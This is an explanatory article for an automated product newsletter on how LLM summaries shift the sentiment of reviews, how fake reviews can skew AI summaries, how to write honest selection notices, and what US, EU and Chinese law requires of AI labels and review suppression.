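The fraction of texts whose labels changed averaged 21.86 per cent across the four models and both kinds of text. The average rose to 26.42 per cent, which the university rounds to 26.5, in the version that Alessa, Somane and colleagues published in December 2025 as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. The increase comes entirely from two added models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-4B, which changed the labels of more than 40 per cent of the interviews. For product reviews alone, the six models averaged about 22 per cent.

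Some of those changes are probably the judge's mistakes. In a check on 500 Amazon reviews, GPT-4o-mini matched the buyers' star ratings 92 per cent of the time. If it misjudged about 8 per cent of reviews and, independently, about 8 per cent of summaries, it would report a change in about 15 per cent of cases even if no summary had changed anything. Three of the four original models scored between 14.5 and 16 per cent on product reviews. The judge's mistakes on a review and on its summary are surely related, so the rate produced by mistakes alone is lower than 15 per cent, but it is unlikely to be zero.

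The models didn't consistently make the tone more positive either. In the preprint, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, which happened to 6 to 7 per cent of reviews with three of the models and 21 per cent with the fourth, Phi-3-mini. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 7.9 per cent of the reviews became more positive and 8.1 per cent became less positive.

These totals may still hide a problem for buyers, because positive reviews usually far outnumber negative ones. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 150 were negative. GPT-3.5-turbo made 76 positive reviews less positive, which would be 11 per cent of them, and 53 negative reviews less negative, which would be 35 per cent. Criticism would then be about three times as likely as praise to be weakened.

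One of the study's own examples shows that not every change is a fault. A buyer spends most of a long review weighing up a tablet, says near the end that she is returning it, and complains about its storage, speakers and battery. The judge labelled her review neutral and GPT-3.5-turbo's summary negative. The summary mentions the return, so it arguably conveys her verdict better than the label "neutral". A peer reviewer objected more generally that shifts of emphasis can be reasonable editorial judgement, and that the study had no human summarisers for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that a review summary should keep the buyer's own judgement, and that humans couldn't do this work at the scale companies use AI.

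To find out whether such changes affect purchases, the researchers showed 70 people either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent for readers of the originals. They would also pay 4.5 per cent more. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says customers were "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is about 60 per cent.

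That effect is large, but the researchers deliberately picked extreme cases, in which a summary had turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the preprint, only about 4 per cent of product reviews changed in that way. If each of those summaries raised willingness to buy by 32 points and the others had no effect, the average increase over all reviews would be little more than one point. That small average is little reassurance to an operator, though, because the whole effect would fall on products that buyers had doubts about.

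### What newer models do

GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 and Phi-3, the models in the UC San Diego study, are several generations behind what a newsletter would use at the end of 2026. Newer measurements cover other kinds of text.

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave a model a position on a debate topic, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked it to write an argument for that position. In a separate call, they asked the same model to identify the position from the argument. Over 112 topics, GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" 99.6 per cent of the time but "agree" only 14.7 per cent. Moderate opinions tended to become extreme. If the same happens with products, a buyer's "quite good" could reach subscribers as "excellent". However, the model had no source text to constrain it, and a comparison with human readers on one topic suggested that some of the drift occurred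 when the model read the arguments rather than when it wrote them.

Training on human preferences seems to have the opposite effect. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, compared small models before and after such training and found that sentiment varied 30 to 40 per cent less across the summaries afterwards, so summaries of delighted and furious texts sounded more alike. Quan and Shen also found that hotels looked more similar in AI summaries than in guests' reviews. Readers learn equally little from summaries that are all flat or all enthusiastic.

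Since the direction depends on the model and the task, an operator can't look up a correction and apply it. A change of version can also disrupt the selection rule. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports how different versions of the same AI models judged the same scientific papers. In one set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95 per cent and Opus 5.5 accepted 21 per cent. Changes to the instructions and software moved any one model by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79. Judging papers is different from rating kettles, but an upgrade could clearly change what a threshold such as 0.70 means.

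### Why summaries can give fake reviews extra weight

A faithful summary of dishonest reviews is still misleading, and the usual method of summarising may make it more so. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, describe how Amazon produces its summaries. Software extracts the keywords that reviewers mention most often and classifies the tone of only the reviews that mention them. A small language model then writes the paragraph. This method ignores any review that mentions none of those keywords, whereas an average star rating counts every review equally.

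Paid reviewers often know little about the product, so they praise general merits and their reviews resemble each other. Genuine buyers describe their own experiences, which vary. Suppose the maker of the Tamsin fan bought six of the fan's 25 reviews, and all six call it powerful. Five of the 19 genuine buyers also mention power, and three of them find the fan weak. Four more complain about four different things: a rattle, a short cord, a dead remote control and a wobbly base. Power is then the most common theme, with 11 mentions, eight of them favourable. In the summary, shoppers read that buyers find the fan powerful and see no mention of the rattle. The bought reviews make up 24 per cent of all reviews but 55 per cent of those that mention power.

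Zhai and Ching's evidence for this is indirect, because outsiders can't see which reviews Amazon's software uses. They confirmed that known fake reviews are longer, more alike and more positive than authentic ones, even at the same star rating. They then compared products with more and less suspect reviews, treating goods sold by Amazon itself as the least suspect. The more suspect products had more positive summaries than expected from their ratings and categories. This pattern disappeared among expensive products, where fake reviews cost more because the seller usually refunds the purchase. This is a useful check because most other differences between the two groups should have remained at higher prices.

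They also found that after Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, the sales ranks of products it sells itself fell by around 10 per cent, while those of suspect products rose by around 20 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because other factors could have changed the ranks over the same period.

A newsletter that uses a shop's AI summary as a source would repeat any such bias. It should work from the individual reviews and keep specific complaints, even when only one buyer makes them. It should also treat the most common praise with caution, particularly for cheap goods, because sellers of products priced around $15 to $40 are reportedly the main buyers of fake reviews.

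### Remedies that researchers have tried

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies. Fifteen dealt with summaries and the other three with factual errors about news. They included instructions to stay unbiased, summarising a text in parts, reordering it, and changing the odds of particular words as the model writes. None worked across the board. These are the framing-change fractions for product reviews with three of the models:

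| Remedy | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.5% | 34.5% |
| Instruction to avoid bias and keep the sentiment | 24.0% | 15.2% | 25.5% |
| Separate summaries of beginning, middle and end | 20.7% | 15.1% | 22.6% |
| Making negative words less likely | 18.9% | 13.6% | 25.0% |

All 15 remedies lowered the fraction for Phi-3-mini but raised it for Llama-3.2-3B. An operator who copied a prompt that worked on a different model could easily raise the fraction.

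Suppressing negative words gave the best result for Llama-3-8B, but it improved the score by less than a point. It would be a bad remedy for a product newsletter, where the problem is missing criticism. The framing-change fraction counts softened complaints and softened compliments together, so a publisher that cares mainly about complaints should count the two separately.

Liu and colleagues had more success with GPT-5.4. They gave the model more time to reason and told it to compare its draft with the position it was supposed to express, then revise the draft if the two didn't match. The second call checked its own answer in the same way. The share of positions preserved rose from 59 to 78 per cent. Krasitskii and colleagues reduced drift by about a fifth by changing how a model is trained, but a newsletter that rents its model can't do that.

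Some travel companies use simpler rules, according to PhocusWire. GetYourGuide always includes the most common criticism alongside the positives. Google Maps produces no summary if it can't find a consistent theme in the reviews, and Booking.com concentrates on properties with at least 15 written reviews from the past three years. GetYourGuide's rule would have put the complaint about the Orrin's lid into the item. It would have worked less well for the Tamsin fan, because genuine buyers mostly complained about different things, so items should also include the most serious complaint.

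### Instructions for the writing step

Put together, the instructions to the model that writes for *New for the Home* could look like this:

The writer should first list the maker's main figures, the number of buyers' reviews, the most common praise, the most common complaint and the most serious complaint, with the source of each and the number of buyers who mention it. The item should use only this list, run to no more than 60 words and say who supplied each figure or opinion. It should report what buyers noticed, not whether they recommend the product, and give faults as measurements or counts, never as matters of taste. The most serious fault should appear in the first half. If space is short, the writer should cut colours and materials before faults. If there are fewer than 15 reviews, the item should leave out buyers' opinions, except complaints about safety. Finally, the writer should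 compare the draft with the list and correct any claim that is stronger or weaker than the evidence listed.

No study has tested this exact text, and the results above are mixed, so it is worth trying on a few dozen products before relying on it. With this text, unlike "be unbiased", an editor can see whether the model followed the instruction. If an item omits the lid, the editor can also check the list to see whether the model misread the reviews (the lid isn't listed) or dropped the lid while writing (it is listed).

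The order of the source texts may also affect the item. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries resembled the beginning of a review more than its middle. The difference was clear in 20 per cent of product reviews with Qwen3-4B and 24 per cent with Gemma 3. If *New for the Home* always supplies the maker's announcement first, the announcement may shape the item more than it should. It could supply the buyers' reviews first instead, with no extra work.

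If the list contains no complaints, the model shouldn't invent one for balance or write "no known faults". If 20 buyers have posted reviews and none mentions a fault, the true rate of complaints among such buyers could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate 20 reviews would contain no complaint about 5 per cent of the time. "None of the 20 buyers who posted reviews reported a fault" is accurate and shows readers how few buyers there were.

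## What to disclose, and whether disclosure corrects the impression

The rewritten Orrin item mentions the sticking lid, but it omits that nobody at *New for the Home* has used the kettle and that the software dropped another 92 products in the month with 108 items. These facts concern the whole feed, so they belong in a notice. Publishers already print several kinds of notice, and the wrong kind can leave a false impression uncorrected.

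### Who wrote it, who paid and what is missing

An AI label discloses that an AI system generated a text. A material connection notice discloses a payment, gift, commission or other tie between the publisher and the seller. A selection notice describes how the publisher chose its items and what it left out. Because each is an honest admission, an operator can easily feel that printing one settles the matter.

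Suppose a retired engineer wrote every item in *New for the Home* by hand and earned nothing from the shops. She would have no AI use to label and no commission to disclose. If she used the same selection rule, her subscribers would still see only the 108 products with favourable texts. Many would still conclude that new products are mostly good, and only a selection notice would address that belief.

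An AI label corrects the belief that a person wrote the item. Some readers may also guess from it that no person tried the kettle, but that guess is unreliable, because software can summarise a laboratory's tests and a person can copy out a press release. A commission notice gives readers a reason to suspect that the newsletter favours things that sell, but they can't tell from it whether the newsletter dropped two products or 92.

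### An AI label on a car site

In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues tested how an AI label affects readers when a text leaves out the faults. They ran a field experiment with a leading car-sales website in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025, randomly dividing 152,634 users into seven groups of about 22,000. One group saw no summary of other customers' reviews. The other six each saw a different combination of summary and label. The summary was either balanced, with strengths and weaknesses, or positive-only, and it had no label, the label "Human Editor-Generated" or the label "AI-Generated".

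One balanced summary praised a car's roomy interior and comfortable ride, then warned that it was expensive to buy and maintain and hard to park in cities. Retailers already use versions of these designs. The researchers' slides give Amazon as an example of a balanced summary with an AI label, and the electronics shop Newegg as an example of a positive-only one.

The researchers counted how many users asked for a dealer appointment and how many bought a car. They then estimated how each version compared with the balanced summary without a label:

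| Summary | Label | Appointments | Coefficient | Purchases | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,741 | – | 60 | – |
| Balanced | None | 1,752 | Baseline | 70 | Baseline |
| Balanced | Human | 1,709 | −0.019 | 97 | 0.085 |
| Balanced | AI | 2,164 | 0.089 | 38 | −0.204 |
| Positive-only | None | 1,934 | 0.041 | 85 | 0.040 |
| Positive-only | Human | 1,905 | 0.031 | 110 | 0.129 |
| Positive-only | AI | 1,768 | −0.007 | 87 | 0.057 |

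These are probit coefficients, so −0.204 does not mean a fall of 20 per cent. A probit model gives each case a score and converts the score into a probability with the normal curve:

P(purchase) = Φ(score)

The AI label roughly halved purchases when the summary included faults, although it had increased appointments. Users in the baseline group had about a 0.10 per cent chance of buying each car they looked at, which corresponds to a score of −3.09. Subtracting 0.204 lowers the score to −3.29 and the chance to about 0.05 per cent.

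Very few people in any group bought a car, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A drop from 70 purchases to 38 is unlikely to be chance, but the counts alone are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds. The smaller differences are less certain. The difference for the human label, 0.085 (standard error 0.050), falls short of the usual threshold for significance. The AI-labelled positive-only summary, with a difference of 0.057 (standard error 0.051), did not differ reliably from the baseline.

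The most useful comparison for the operator of a positive-only feed is between the two positive-only summaries that differ only in whether they had an AI label. Without the label, 85 people bought a car, and with it, 87 did. The two extra sales are no evidence for the slides' claim that AI disclosure "boosts purchase" when a summary is positive-only. The label reduced appointments by about 8 per cent, so it may have made some people hesitate early on, but it didn't reduce purchases, which should have fallen if buyers had taken it as a warning that something was missing.

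Choi and colleagues suggest that people assume an AI has read a great many reviews, which makes both its praise and its criticism more credible. In their account, the praise brings people to the dealer, but the criticism weighs heavily when they are about to spend $62,000. They report that the label's effects in both directions were stronger for cars with more reviews. That fits this explanation, but the researchers did not ask users what they believed about the AI. If the explanation is right, a label such as "AI read thousands of reviews for you" would make a feed that leaves out criticism more persuasive.

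The results also give sellers who must label their AI summaries an unfortunate incentive to leave out the faults. Among the labelled summaries, doing so raised purchases from 38 to 87.

Choi and colleagues conclude that blanket labelling rules may backfire and hurt platforms. They ask regulators for flexibility about when and how companies disclose AI, and want research on mixed labels such as "AI-generated and human editor-curated". But a lost sale may serve the buyer well, for example if they decide against a car after reading that it is expensive to maintain. The slides report sales but not whether buyers were later satisfied, so they can't show whether the label led people to better or worse decisions.

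The result also may not carry over from a $62,000 car to a $49 kettle. Subscribers have less to lose from a bad kettle, so they may pay less attention to both the faults and the label. For each type of summary, purchases were highest with the human label, which may tempt an operator to add "Edited by our team", even though that would be false at *New for the Home*.

### A vague warning and an exact rule

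An AI label does not disclose the selection. *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) reports an experiment with 186 students at the University of Valencia that tested what happens when people learn about the selection.

Each student had a virtual urn of 100 balls, with an equal chance that 10, 40 or 60 were red. The rest were blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, replacing each one before the next draw. It showed the student every red ball it drew, but each blue ball it drew had only a 10 per cent chance of being shown. The student then guessed how many of the 100 balls were red. A correct guess in one randomly chosen round earned €10.

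The students differed only in what they knew about the process. A third knew the exact rule. Another third knew that the computer drew five balls and held some back, but not which ones. The rest knew only that they would see between zero and five balls each round.

Suppose that an urn has 40 red balls. Over ten rounds, the computer draws about 20 red balls and 30 blue ones. It shows all 20 red balls but only about three of the blue ones, so 87 per cent of the visible balls are red. Someone who takes these for a fair sample will guess 60. Someone who knows the rule can work out that 20 of the 50 balls drawn were red, or 40 per cent, and guess correctly. Under this rule, even an urn with ten red balls typically produces a visible sample that is just over half red.

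Students who knew the exact rule guessed 60 in 31.3 per cent of rounds, close to the correct share of one third. Those who knew only that some balls were missing guessed 60 in 53.1 per cent of rounds, and those with no hint did so in 56.6 per cent. The last two figures are not statistically different, so the hint had little or no effect. By the tenth round, the average guess was 36.6 among students who knew the exact rule, almost exactly the true average, but about 50 in the other two groups.

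The students who knew the rule still made mistakes, but their mistakes were no longer biased towards red. Only 54.8 per cent of them won the prize, compared with 46.8 per cent of those with the hint and 38.7 per cent of those without.

The students without the exact rule had reason to doubt their samples. They knew no urn was more than 60 per cent red, yet many of them saw almost nothing but red balls, round after round. They became more confident rather than more cautious, and on average they were as confident as the students who knew the rule. López-Pérez and colleagues think people ignore a selection rule they don't know, even if they realise one exists, because they cannot calculate with it, so warning people that a sample may be biased is apparently not enough.

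A subscriber who reads "We select our favourites" learns that the newsletter leaves products out, but not how many or what was wrong with them. "We examined 200, published 108 and tested none" is a much stronger disclosure, because she can see from it that the newsletter left out 92 products and didn't test any of the 200.

The newsletter should also say that it left out the 92 products because the texts about them were less favourable. Without that reason, readers could even take the numbers as a boast. Students given only the hint knew that the computer drew five balls each round, so they could count the missing ones. They still guessed too high, not knowing that the missing balls were nearly all blue.

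Readers can sometimes infer the reason for a selection. López-Pérez and colleagues, citing earlier work by Koehler and Mercer, give the example of an advertisement that mentions an investment company's two successful funds. A person who learns that the company runs 28 others will probably realise that it advertised its best. Most people know why companies advertise, but they have much less experience of newsletters that drop products automatically.

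An exact rule doesn't always work either. Many of Enke's participants knew the rule and still neglected the missing values, but their task required more arithmetic than that of the students in Valencia, who only had to choose between three numbers. López-Pérez and colleagues also suspect that people who know the rule will ignore it if the problem is complicated enough. So a notice should give the number of missing products instead of leaving readers to subtract, and "a rating below 0.70" is no use to a subscriber, though it is exact.

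### Notices that readers miss

All the students in Valencia had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before they could begin. Newsletter subscribers face no such test, so they may never see a notice, and a notice they don't see can't correct their impression. In its guidelines on AI transparency, the European Commission (2026) does not accept a disclosure as clear if people can easily overlook it, for example because it is in terms of use "that are often not read by users". This is a regulator's judgement rather than a measurement of what users read.

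The confidence of the students in Valencia may explain why people don't look for such information. López-Pérez and colleagues point out that people who have few doubts about their conclusions are unlikely to seek details of how the evidence was selected. The subscribers who most need a "How we choose" page therefore have little reason to click on it.

People may read a disclosure and still not use it, just as Jin and colleagues' participants gained nothing from the statistics on withheld numbers. Enke's on-screen reminder did help, so a notice placed where readers decide, such as next to a "buy" button, has a better chance of working than a fuller explanation they read once when they subscribe.

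A disclosure can also make people trust a feed more than they should. The master's thesis *Says who?* describes interviews with eight shoppers who looked at AI summaries of reviews. All of them said they would still do their own research, and they distrusted the summaries partly because they didn't fully understand how the AI produced them. Eight people are too few to show how common this view is, but if it is common, a friendly explanation of the software could remove a useful doubt without telling anybody about the lid. More trust is not in itself a good sign without testing, so an operator should judge a notice by whether readers end up with more accurate beliefs.

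### What the EU and China require

Legal rules on AI labels don't fill the gap. The European Union's main rule for published text is Article 50(4) of the AI Act. Under the current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, an organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if it publishes the text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements left this rule in place. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says regulators can take account of a company's small size.

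Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to mark generated output in a form that machines can detect. This duty now also applies to companies whose systems were already on the market, which had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marks won't help readers of short product items much, because the EU's voluntary code of practice exempts text of fewer than about 150 words from watermarking, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. A mark that only machines can read also doesn't satisfy a publisher's duty to tell people.

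If *New for the Home* started an edition in Ireland, its items would count as published, because the guidelines cover text that reaches a fairly large number of unrelated readers, including paying subscribers. But most items would probably not need a label, because the European Commission exempts AI text in a company's advertisements or product descriptions from the duty, as long as the text contains no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

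"Consumer safety" is on the Commission's list of matters of public interest, so a recall notice that software writes and publishes would very likely need a label. A warning that a lid sticks on a kettle full of boiling water might need one too, but under this exclusion the original cheerful item might not. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by labelling every item.

The duty to label text has an important exception. A publisher need not disclose the use of AI if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The guidelines set a high standard for both conditions:

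- A reviewer must have relevant knowledge and deliberately examine the substance of the text, which includes checking the facts. Alternatively, an editor must exercise real control, with the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.
- Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and the mere existence of an editorial policy are not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies.
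- Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find their identity and contact details easily.

Publishers that sign the code of practice must also document their review process, according to Paul, Weiss. About 190 organisations had signed by 31 July. Signing is optional, but publishers that don't sign have to show regulators that their own measures are adequate.

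*New for the Home* can't currently use the exception, because nobody there checks the items. If it hired an editor to compare every item with its sources, it could drop the AI label. The editor would probably notice that the complaints about the lid were missing, which would be an improvement. But she could approve all 108 items without ever seeing the 92 rejected products, and subscribers would then have neither an AI label nor a notice about the selection. Although the guidelines quote another EU law, the European Media Freedom Act, which defines editorial responsibility as including control over what a publisher selects, Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell readers about the selection.

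China's labelling rules came into force on 1 September 2025. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* explains that they apply to any information that AI technology generates or synthesises. According to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), anyone who publishes such content through an online service must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. The duty is not limited to matters of public interest, so a Chinese edition of the newsletter would have to declare even a harmless item about a kettle.

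Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies that provide AI services must add a visible label where generated text could confuse the public. The label can go at the beginning or end of the text, at a suitable point in the middle, or prominently in the surrounding interface. They must also add a hidden label to the file's data. A compulsory national standard sets the format, which can be as simple as the letters "AI".

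In February 2026, Yu Yonghe, an official at the same regulator, described the system's purpose in an article. According to the summary in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, labels should show which content is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. These all concern a text's origin, so a publisher can comply fully in both China and the EU and still let readers believe that its 108 products are the whole market.

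### Notices for *New for the Home*

A bad notice for the month with 108 items might read:

> We use AI to help bring you our favourite new products. We may earn a commission on some purchases.

Suppose a fully automated newsletter carries a notice saying that software "helps" choose "our favourite" products and that the newsletter "may earn" a commission. The notice would typically appear in small grey type at the bottom. "Helps" suggests that a person makes the final choice, and "our favourite" suggests that somebody has compared the products. Neither is true, so the notice strengthens the implied endorsement. "May earn" is also too vague if the newsletter earns a commission from every link.

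A fair notice would be placed above the first item:

> Our software chooses well-reviewed products and writes about them. We do not test the products. We earn a commission when you buy through our links.

This disclosure corrects the belief that someone tried the kettle and reveals the AI and the commission, and subscribers are likely to see it. But a subscriber still doesn't know how much is missing, so she is in much the same position regarding the wider market as the students who had only a hint. "Good reviews" isn't quite accurate either, because the software counts the maker's own announcement as a favourable text.

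A good notice would give the numbers and the reason:

> This month our software scanned what makers, buyers or reviewers wrote about 200 new products. We show you the 108 they described favourably and left out the other 92 because their descriptions were less favourable. We have not tested any of the 200. AI wrote these items, and we earn a commission when you buy through our links.

It belongs directly under the newsletter's title, in the same type size as the items. Readers who arrive at a product's web page from a search engine will never see it there, so each page also needs a short version next to the "buy" button:

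> Not tested by us. Picked for favourable write-ups; 92 other products left out this month. AI-written. We earn commission.

The Commission's guidelines follow similar reasoning about AI labels. If people may foreseeably miss the beginning of something, a disclosure there is not enough by itself. (US law has its own "clear and conspicuous" standard, which the next section explains.)

The software should take the numbers in the notice from the log of examined products each month. In a typical month the newsletter includes only 60 products, so a fixed figure of 108 would be false and would make the selection look less strict than it is. The reasons have to match the log too. If seven of the 92 omitted products were left out only because no shop had a working link, the notice should say that the newsletter left out 85 for unfavourable texts and seven for lack of a link.

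López-Pérez and colleagues tested students with urns, not newsletter subscribers, so the good notice applies their results reasonably but has no direct proof. Even if everybody reads it, the notice corrects only the impression that nearly everything new is well received. Subscribers still won't know how many of the published products are good, because the operator doesn't know either.

A notice also cannot make up for omitting a fault from an item. If the original Orrin item appeared under "We have not tested any of the 200", a careful subscriber would conclude that the newsletter had no way of knowing whether the lid worked, but its software had read nine complaints about it. The notice would then be a half-truth, and the only remedy is to mention the lid problem in the item.

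## When the law treats selection and tone as a claim

Every sentence in the original Orrin item is true, but in several areas of law that is no defence. Under consumer law in the US, the EU and the UK, a message can be misleading because of the impression it gives, and under US securities law a company can be liable for praise that somebody else wrote. How much of this applies to *New for the Home* depends mainly on whether anyone behind it earns money when a kettle sells.

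### The US deception test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive acts and practices in commerce. In its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the FTC said it looks for a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do.

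"Likely to mislead" means that the FTC doesn't have to find a subscriber who bought the Orrin by mistake. The misleading reading doesn't have to be the most common one either, because the FTC counts a practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If 70 per cent of subscribers took the newsletter for a plain listing and 30 per cent thought that somebody had tried the kettle, the operator could not use the majority's reading as a defence. The lid is material if people who knew about it would choose another kettle.

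Courts judge the net impression, which is what a message as a whole conveys to a reasonable reader. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), companies had mailed small cheques that looked like refunds. Anyone who cashed one signed up for an internet service with a monthly charge. A federal appeals court found the mailing deceptive even though the small print explained this accurately. By the same reasoning, the Orrin's headline, photograph and "buy" button count along with its 60 words, and one accurate line at the foot of the page may not be enough to correct a misleading impression.

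The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead, because the test concerns the effect on consumers. An operator can therefore break the law even if nobody instructed its software to deceive. The operator's knowledge does affect the penalties, as in the rule on consumer reviews described below.

Silence is harder to prosecute than a misleading statement. International Harvester sold tractors that could spray hot fuel when somebody loosened the fuel cap, and it didn't warn farmers properly. In 1984, the FTC held that this failure was a pure omission and so not deceptive, but that it was unfair. Unfairness is a separate offence under Section 5 and covers serious harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The Orrin item is a half-truth, so it is easier to attack as deception than the newsletter's silence about the 140 dropped products.

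### What the Endorsement Guides treat as misleading

The FTC's Endorsement Guides interpret Section 5 but are not law, so the agency would still have to prove deception in court. But the Guides show what the agency is likely to pursue.

In one example, a film critic's review is not an endorsement when it appears in her own publication. It becomes one when the film's producer quotes it in an advertisement, because readers take the excerpt as the critic's opinion and not the producer's. If the excerpt doesn't fairly reflect the review, the advertisement is deceptive. So when Orrin's own marketing quotes a buyer's praise for "a thin, steady stream" from a review that goes on to complain about the lid, Orrin has distorted the buyer's opinion even though it copied the words exactly.

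Another example is a camping shop whose product pages show customers' reviews, the average rating and the number of reviews at each star level. The FTC takes such a page to represent what the buyers who submitted reviews think, so leaving out reviews with fewer than four stars is misleading. The shop may refuse reviews that contain profanity, even if most are negative, but only if it refuses the positive ones too. It can't pick a glowing review itself and label it "the most helpful". A manufacturer that passes only its favourable reviews to an independent site also misleads people, so a newsletter that gathers reviews from manufacturers' data feeds may be repeating their deception.

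As the profanity example shows, operators can test any rule that looks neutral by applying it to favourable and unfavourable texts that share the same feature and checking that it treats both alike.

The guides are stricter still about ranking sites. If a headphone site accepts money for higher positions, disclosing the payments doesn't help, because the payments determine the ranking. A site also misleads readers if its method ranks products higher because their sellers have a relationship with the site. *New for the Home* may inadvertently have this problem. Its rule dropped the Pell mop because it had no working shop link, and if only links that pay commission count as working, a commercial tie determines what subscribers see.

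Where a disclosure can help, it must be "clear and conspicuous", which the guides define as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online, it should be unavoidable. A disclosure is inadequate if it appears only after a click on "more", or if it works on a computer but not on a phone. Nothing else in the message may contradict it, so "We have not tested these products" under the headline "Our favourites" would probably not be enough.

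Even a prominent disclaimer can fail. The FTC tested advertisements that paired satisfied customers' stories with the words "Results not typical", and others with a stronger warning that readers were unlikely to get similar results. Neither disclaimer did enough to stop people from assuming the stories were typical. The FTC prefers advertisers to state the usual result, such as "the average homeowner saves $35 per month". This fits the urn experiment, in which an exact rule worked but a vague hint did little. Similarly, a report of nine complaints from 70 buyers gives readers more to reason with than "individual experiences may vary".

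### Fashion Nova and the reviews that nobody approved

In the leading US case on hidden negative reviews, Fashion Nova, an online clothing retailer in California, used another company's software to manage the reviews on its site. According to the FTC's complaint, the software by default posted four- and five-star reviews automatically and held lower-rated ones for the company's approval. Fashion Nova approved none of the held reviews from late 2015 until November 2019, so hundreds of thousands of them never appeared.

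The FTC announced the case in January 2022, its first about a company's efforts to conceal negative reviews. It alleged that Fashion Nova had misrepresented its published reviews as reflecting the views of all buyers who submitted one. The FTC finalised a settlement that March, under which Fashion Nova paid $4.2 million and had to post all reviews of products it was still selling, except any that were obscene, sexually explicit, racist, unlawful or irrelevant. Digital Commerce 360 reported that the company disputed the whole complaint and denied any wrongdoing. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

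This could happen without anyone writing a false review or even reading a true one, because holding reviews "for approval" filters them out if nobody checks the queue. The setting was also common. In its notice of a later rule on reviews, the FTC (2024) mentioned another investigation in which it learned of more than 4,500 merchants that automatically published only four- and five-star reviews. If *New for the Home* sent every product rated below 0.70 to a folder called "look at later", its operator would be in much the same position after a few months of not opening it.

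Fashion Nova, however, was selling its own clothes and had a page that claimed to show what customers thought of them. *New for the Home* quotes reviews from elsewhere and has no such page. The FTC objected to the suppression of reviews, and businesses still have some freedom to choose which ones to highlight. According to *FTC Settles with Company Over Failure to Post Negative Reviews*, an account of the case by the law firm Kelley Drye, there are ways to highlight positive reviews without mentioning negative ones, but it gets trickier when a company moves from highlighting to suppressing.

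### What section 465.7 forbids

The FTC's Consumer Review Rule took effect on 21 October 2024. The agency wanted it partly because the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* had removed its main way of getting refunds for consumers. The rule provides a quicker way, and courts can also impose civil penalties for knowing violations.

Section 465.7, on review suppression, contains two prohibitions. One bars using groundless legal threats, physical threats, intimidation or certain false public accusations to prevent a negative review or get it removed. The accusation counts only if the business knows it is false or makes it with reckless disregard for the truth.

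The other prohibition deals more directly with selection. A business must not materially misrepresent, expressly or by implication, that the consumer reviews in the review section of its site are most or all of those submitted, when it is withholding some because of their low ratings or negative sentiment. A breach requires both the suppression and the false impression, so a shop that headed its page "A selection of our five-star reviews" would probably not breach the section, since it wouldn't be implying that the page showed most or all of its reviews.

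The FTC's staff have published answers about the rule's scope, which are not binding and offer no guarantee against prosecution. Several practices that favour positive reviews fall outside section 465.7 but may still break Section 5:

| Practice | Section 465.7 | Section 5 of the FTC Act |
|---|---|---|
| Placing five-star reviews at the top by default | Not covered | Possible breach if negative reviews become hard to find |
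| Using only glowing reviews in marketing | Not covered | Possible breach if they are unrepresentative |
| Excluding every review that discusses only customer service | Allowed if positive and negative ones are treated equally | Possible breach |

The same staff answers suggest that asking only happy customers for reviews, which the rule doesn't specifically prohibit, could break Section 5 as well.

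Section 465.7 almost certainly doesn't apply to *New for the Home* as it stands. The rule defines a consumer review as a consumer's evaluation submitted to and published on a site or platform for such evaluations. The Orrin item is a summary that software wrote from reviews published elsewhere. If the newsletter invited subscribers to post their own reviews and applied its favourable-only filter to them, the section would apply.

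### Enforcement since the rule took effect

In 2025, the FTC took action against NextMed, a telemedicine firm that sold weight-loss programmes, alleging misleading prices, fake reviews and deceptive weight-loss claims. It later approved a final order. The case didn't depend on the new rule. By December, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FTC had alleged a breach of that rule in only one case, against Growth Cave, a company accused mainly of false claims about earnings. The FTC can therefore still act against an operator who falls outside section 465.7.

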